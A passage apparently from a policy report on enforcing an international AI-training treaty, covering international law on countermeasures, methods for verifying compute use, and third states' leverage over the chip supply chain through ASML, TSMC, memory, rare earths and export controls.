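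Cyber sabotage and chip seizures should be treated separately from airstrikes, though the draft groups them together. Sabotage that only interrupts B's training may not count as a use of force. It would still usually violate B's rights, but an injured state might be able to justify it as a countermeasure. C could more easily defend seizing a shipment on its own territory than sending soldiers to take chips from B.

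### What drafters can change by consent

An AI treaty can settle many of these questions among its members. It could provide that a training run above the limit injures every party, so members would not have to argue over Article 54. It could also let them respond to such a breach by withholding chips or market access, but not by starting training. Members could accept the ICJ's jurisdiction with no right to opt out, and authorize interim trade measures while a case is pending.

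The treaty should forbid keeping an illegally trained model as well as training it. Otherwise, once the run ended, B could argue that it had stopped breaking the agreement and had no model to surrender. Members could also deposit money abroad and waive immunity for it in advance, so the state holding the deposit would not face Belgium's problem.

The parties to an AI agreement can waive their WTO rights against each other, but other WTO members would keep theirs. In 2003 the WTO temporarily waived its rules so that participants in a certification scheme could ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants, to stop rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars. A similar waiver could protect suppliers who refused to sell chips to states outside an AI agreement. It would affect those states' trade rights because they accepted the waiver procedure when they joined the WTO. A waiver formally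 requires approval from three quarters of the members, but the WTO usually decides by consensus, which would let the United States or China block it.

Advance consent to force is much less secure. A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory, but it is doubtful that a treaty clause can replace the invitation if the government in power objects. Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved a right to "take action" in a 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, but Cyprus has always denied that the treaty permitted force. The parties to Scher and colleagues' draft could promise not to treat a strike on one of them as aggression. But states cannot exempt themselves from the ban on aggression by agreement, so a promise that permitted otherwise illegal force might be void.

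Such clauses have no legal effect on a state that never joined. Members may refuse to trade with it as far as their other agreements allow, but its refusal to sign is not a breach, and their agreement gives them no right to bomb it. The draft would also allow force against a state after it withdraws. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. But those sanctions bound North Korea because it was still a UN member, and the resolution did not authorize force.

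## What outsiders can see of AI development, and what they can withhold

International law often lets state C stop selling chips to state B. But C's refusal enforces an agreement only if C knows what B did and sells something B cannot easily do without. In late 2026 a few third states sold such things, but none of them could find out on its own what a closed data center was computing.

### Signs that B cannot easily hide

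Training a large model takes chips, electricity and buildings. Satellites can photograph new data halls, substations and cooling plants, and customs records and company accounts reveal much of the trade in chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that such evidence can show a state the broad shape of a rival's computing without the rival's cooperation, but not the details of what the machines compute. They doubt that even hacking and espionage could provide reliable, continuing access to those details.

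Small violations are harder to see. The 10,000 H100 chips that could pass MIRI's training limit in a little over two days would draw about 15 megawatts with their servers and cooling, which is ordinary for a commercial data center. B could also divide them among several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect better distributed training methods to let several groups of a few thousand chips carry out one large run. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers.

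C's sales records then become useful evidence of how many chips B could have. Each H100, for example, uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. If B's suppliers had bought a million stacks, B could have at most 200,000 of these chips. That limit would be too low if smugglers or B's own factories had supplied more stacks.

Even very large equipment can be hard to trace. Only the Dutch company ASML commercially makes machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and each one is about the size of a bus. In June 2026, American officials worried that one might have reached China, where ASML is not allowed to sell them. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that the company denied shipping one.

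C can learn from a chip count how much B could have computed, but not what it did compute. B's defense was that its chips were serving an existing model to customers, which looks much like training from outside. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to distinguish the two by power use alone if a government was trying to disguise its training, though seeing the code for a while first would help.

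A's intelligence service might know the answer. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify. C had this difficulty with the intercepted message that A would not publish.

### What requires B's consent

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each reveal whether large-scale computing follows agreed rules. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that record power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering by governments. The technical methods need access to the monitored party's data centers, and interviews need access to its employees.

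Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. States could introduce whistleblower programs and interviews much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Their report is a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

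Inspectors could start work immediately if B admitted them. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the data center. That link can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Engineers could probably set up these limits by slightly modifying existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. If B had accepted such limits, C would have had good reason to believe that B's chips were only serving customers.

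Without such limits, B would have to account for how it used its chips. It could keep a log of every computation, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of entries to check it. If 5% of the entries conceal forbidden training, the chance that a sample of *k* entries includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or about 95% for a sample of 60. A small sample is therefore enough if inspectors can recognize a false entry when they rerun it, but it would not reveal chips that B never declared.

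A system that reliably detected the largest AI projects could still miss runs that MIRI's treaty forbids. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would exceed the treaty's limit in about 23 days.

If B refuses access, C at least learns of the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself.

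### A data center that neither rival controls

B has good reason to keep inspectors away from its models, since anyone who can examine a model closely may be able to steal it. To solve this, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that a third state or an international body would run and both rivals would inspect and guard.

B's computers would first produce a cryptographic commitment for each batch of data they processed. This is a short string that does not reveal the data but would change if B later substituted different data. B would then encrypt the original data and send it to the neutral center. The center would check that the data matched the string, run tests that A had supplied, publish the result and delete everything else. This would keep B's model hidden from A and A's tests hidden from B.

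C could read the published result without learning either side's secrets, and would have reason to trust it because two rivals with opposite interests had both examined the equipment. Harack and colleagues think that hosting such a center would give a state little power over the others, especially if several countries hosted one. They expect each rival to want the right to wipe the center's memory in an emergency. If B did so during a test, there would be no result, but C would know who had stopped it.

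Nobody has built such a center. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly begin immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution and that letting two rivals inspect everything makes them harder. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in 2027, C would have to rely on inspectors, informants and chip counts until about 2032.

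Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most methods to need years of research. The three reports agree on much of this, but they are not independent, because Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher each worked on two of them. Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty.

### What third states can withhold

Suppose the inspectors have confirmed a violation. The next table lists what third states could withhold. The market shares are estimates for 2025.

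| What a state could withhold | Who controls it | When it would slow a project that owns its chips | Is one state enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | The Netherlands, through ASML | After years, as fewer new chips become available | Yes |
| Servicing of older chipmaking machines | Mainly the Netherlands, also Japan | After a year or more, through fewer new chips | Nearly, for ASML's machines |
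| Chip fabrication | Taiwan, through TSMC, with about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue | Within months, if the project needs more chips | Nearly |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, with about four fifths of sales; the United States has most of the rest | Within months, once stocks run out | Against China, nearly; against the United States, only partly |
| Chipmaking materials and tools | Japan, with about nine tenths of the most advanced light-sensitive coatings | After stocks run out and chip output falls | For some products |
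| Access to customers | The EU, India, Japan and other large markets | Only if lost sales reduce its budget | No |
| Hosting of data centers | Each host country | Immediately, for chips on its territory | Only for those chips |

Apart from hosting, none of these would stop a run on chips that B already has. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chip stocks of states outside its treaty to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but that would be slow. If B had 100,000 H100s and a tenth of those remaining failed each year, its stock would take 22 years to fall below 10,000, and even that many could pass the treaty's limit in days. An embargo matters more to a project that needs to keep growing. If B had planned to double its stock every year, a two-year embargo would leave it with a quarter of the chips it had planned for, even if none failed.

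The chip supply chain helps enforcers because making a chip requires every stage of production. An embargo on a product needs all of its makers to join, but a state that monopolizes one stage of chipmaking can block the whole chain alone. This also gives each state an excuse to leave the embargo to another.

Who can act depends on which superpower broke the agreement. China makes AI chips in its own factories, using Dutch and Japanese machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese factories probably run more than 300 of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The factories can use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, though this costs more and causes more defects. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance,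 the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. China's two main memory makers have already bought enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take longer to work than a ban on servicing.

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC makes almost all of them. If TSMC stopped production, deliveries of new chips to American data centers would end within months, the time it takes to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor. The Taiwanese government would find it hard to stop production in Arizona, where TSMC has also begun making AI chips. A larger obstacle to cutting off supply is that Taiwan depends on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. Taiwan has more leverage over the United States than any other government, but is probably the least able to use it. South Korea and Japan,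 which both host American troops, are in a similar but less extreme position.

A supplier with a high market share can also have less leverage than that share suggests. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licenses for three chemicals that South Korea's chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese companies. The chipmakers used their stocks, found some other sources, including a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and kept producing. Japan did issue licenses, so this was not a test of a full embargo.

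Hosting computing clusters gives a state the fastest means of enforcement, since it can cut off their electricity. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large computing clusters, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the clusters it had counted, and China about 15%. Neither would have much reason to conduct a forbidden training run in a country that might shut it down.

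Closing a market would not interrupt training, and most governments would need new laws first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules for general-purpose AI in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions without a leading developer. Only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the official bodies that test models could act on the results.

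Researchers also disagree about whether a large market can change how a company builds its models. Schwab and colleagues cite one who expects developers to sell the same model everywhere and merely give European customers more paperwork. Another argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so building a different model for each market would cost too much. If the second is right, Europe could influence the models that companies sell worldwide.

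### Dutch and Japanese chip controls

The Netherlands has already withheld its best chipmaking machines from China at the request of the United States. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more equipment. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools that July, and the Netherlands began controlling exports of its more advanced DUV machines in September.

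The United States did not always wait for the Dutch government to agree before controlling ASML's exports. It claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the light source for its EUV machines comes from San Diego. In October 2023 the United States used this authority to restrict two older ASML models that the Dutch government had not restricted. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. A year later the Netherlands took over the licensing of both models and copied the relevant American wording.

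The Dutch government had reasons besides American pressure to restrict ASML. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* quotes the trade minister at the time as saying she had acted "for our security", and describes a new prime minister, formerly head of the intelligence service AIVD, who was already deeply suspicious of China. The previous government had disagreed with Washington several times, mainly over maintenance. The controls show that suppliers can coordinate restrictions for years despite losing sales, which is encouraging for an AI agreement. But these suppliers acted alongside a superpower that shared their suspicions, so the case is weak evidence of what they would do if that superpower broke the agreement.

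In 2026 the Dutch government began to resist the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American controls on China. In *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Zhang (2026) reports that the deadline could be extended by up to 90 days. If talks then failed and further delay would damage American security, the US Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions itself. The restrictions would cover new machines as well as repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories.

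The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament "we will not simply be told what to do". He said that if Congress passed the act, he would ask the administration not to enforce it, and that the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether they needed countermeasures. ASML's finance chief estimated that a complete ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. In late November the act's sponsors still expected to attach it to the annual defense bill.

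Dutch critics also complain that Washington exempts its own companies. IO+ reports that the United States let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. If the United States asked C to stop its sales because China had broken an AI agreement, C might wonder whether American companies would keep selling.

### China's minerals and the Nexperia dispute

China can press the same suppliers through other industries. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors and many machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them. Some European and American car plants stopped work within weeks for lack of magnets. In October it announced controls on some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, including certain uses in advanced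 chipmaking. This resembled the American claim over ASML's machines. China suspended the October rules the following month as part of a truce.

China's rare-earth controls can thus hurt C sooner than C's machine embargo would hurt China, and they affect carmakers that have nothing to do with AI. Companies may also have to choose which government to disobey. IO+ reports that, under decrees issued in 2026, China can severely punish a foreign firm for abandoning a contract because of another country's sanctions.

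China retaliated quickly when the Dutch government tried to control a single company. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that cars need in large numbers. At the end of September 2025, the government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, citing economic security, and an Amsterdam court soon removed its Chinese chief executive. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to go if Nexperia was to avoid US export restrictions. The government denied acting for this reason, and the papers don't prove that it did.

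Nexperia's Dutch managers had legal backing, but about 70% of the company's chips went through packaging plants in China. On 4 October China banned the export of those chips, and carmakers soon ran short, according to Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its own order later that month. The White House had announced the resumption of Nexperia's exports as part of Trump's truce with Xi, so the two superpowers helped settle a dispute that had begun between China and the Netherlands.

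In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of suspected mismanagement at Nexperia and kept the former chief executive out, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*. That November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, claiming they had built a rival supply chain in China that disrupted its business (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). The court also ordered Wingtech and others to drop certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if they refused. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect there, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

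Nexperia's chips gave China leverage, even though they are cheap and other companies make similar ones, because carmakers kept small stocks and needed time to approve replacements. C should therefore find out which simple products it buys from B, and how long its stocks of them would last, before it threatens to withhold an advanced product from B. Coalition members could prepare by building shared stocks, which would cost less than compensating a closed car plant.

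### Cutting off an American model

The United States can act even faster than China. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US directive to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The letter required a license for "any destination worldwide" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

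The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, an article from a minor outlet, adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the license requirement.

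The government seems to have wanted to close a security gap, not to coerce its allies. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the company that had found it. The loss was also limited, since foreign companies that used Fable 5 were without it for less than three weeks and could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime.

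A deliberate threat against C could be more effective. The June directive cut off American customers too, but a company can block a whole country much more easily than it can sort its users by nationality, so Washington could punish C with little harm to Americans. The threat would also become stronger as C's businesses came to depend on the newest models. C would lose access within hours, long before its own refusal to supply chips or machines affected American training.

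### Whether the leverage is shared, shrinking or already used

Brookings argued in September 2026 that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological choice. The table supports part of this claim. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stopped exporting their products, within a year the world would be making very few new advanced AI chips. But preserving a choice of suppliers is much easier than forcing a superpower to stop training. MIRI's team is confident that the chip supply can be controlled, but assumes a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies.

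Leicht thinks the middle powers' position is getting worse. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his view, states without a leading developer suffer disruption from AI but receive few of the gains. They also cite a Chatham House report that predicts meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border crisis, because companies hold the data on their models' abilities, rivalry prevents binding promises, and institutions cannot enforce anything.

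The evidence on the chip supply chain is more mixed than Leicht suggests. China is trying to build its own version of every stage, and a state-backed team had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by the end of 2025, though the machine had not yet made working chips. American factories are also replacing a little of what Taiwan makes. But demand for ASML's machines has grown with the boom in data centers. The company expected sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, over a third more than in 2025, and still could not meet demand. China's share of those sales was likely to fall from 29.1% to about 20%, so losing Chinese customers would cost ASML a smaller share of its sales than before.

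A stronger objection is that this leverage is already committed to one side. The Netherlands cannot threaten to withhold EUV machines if China breaks an AI agreement, because China already cannot buy them. If the MATCH Act also ended servicing, the Dutch would lose their most effective remaining threat. They could still offer to restore sales as a reward for compliance, but the United States could block those sales through its authority over American parts.

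The Dutch government says it wants to judge export licenses case by case instead of imposing blanket bans. Its reasons are sovereignty and trade, but a supplier would need the same freedom in order to make its sales to China depend on whether China kept an AI agreement.
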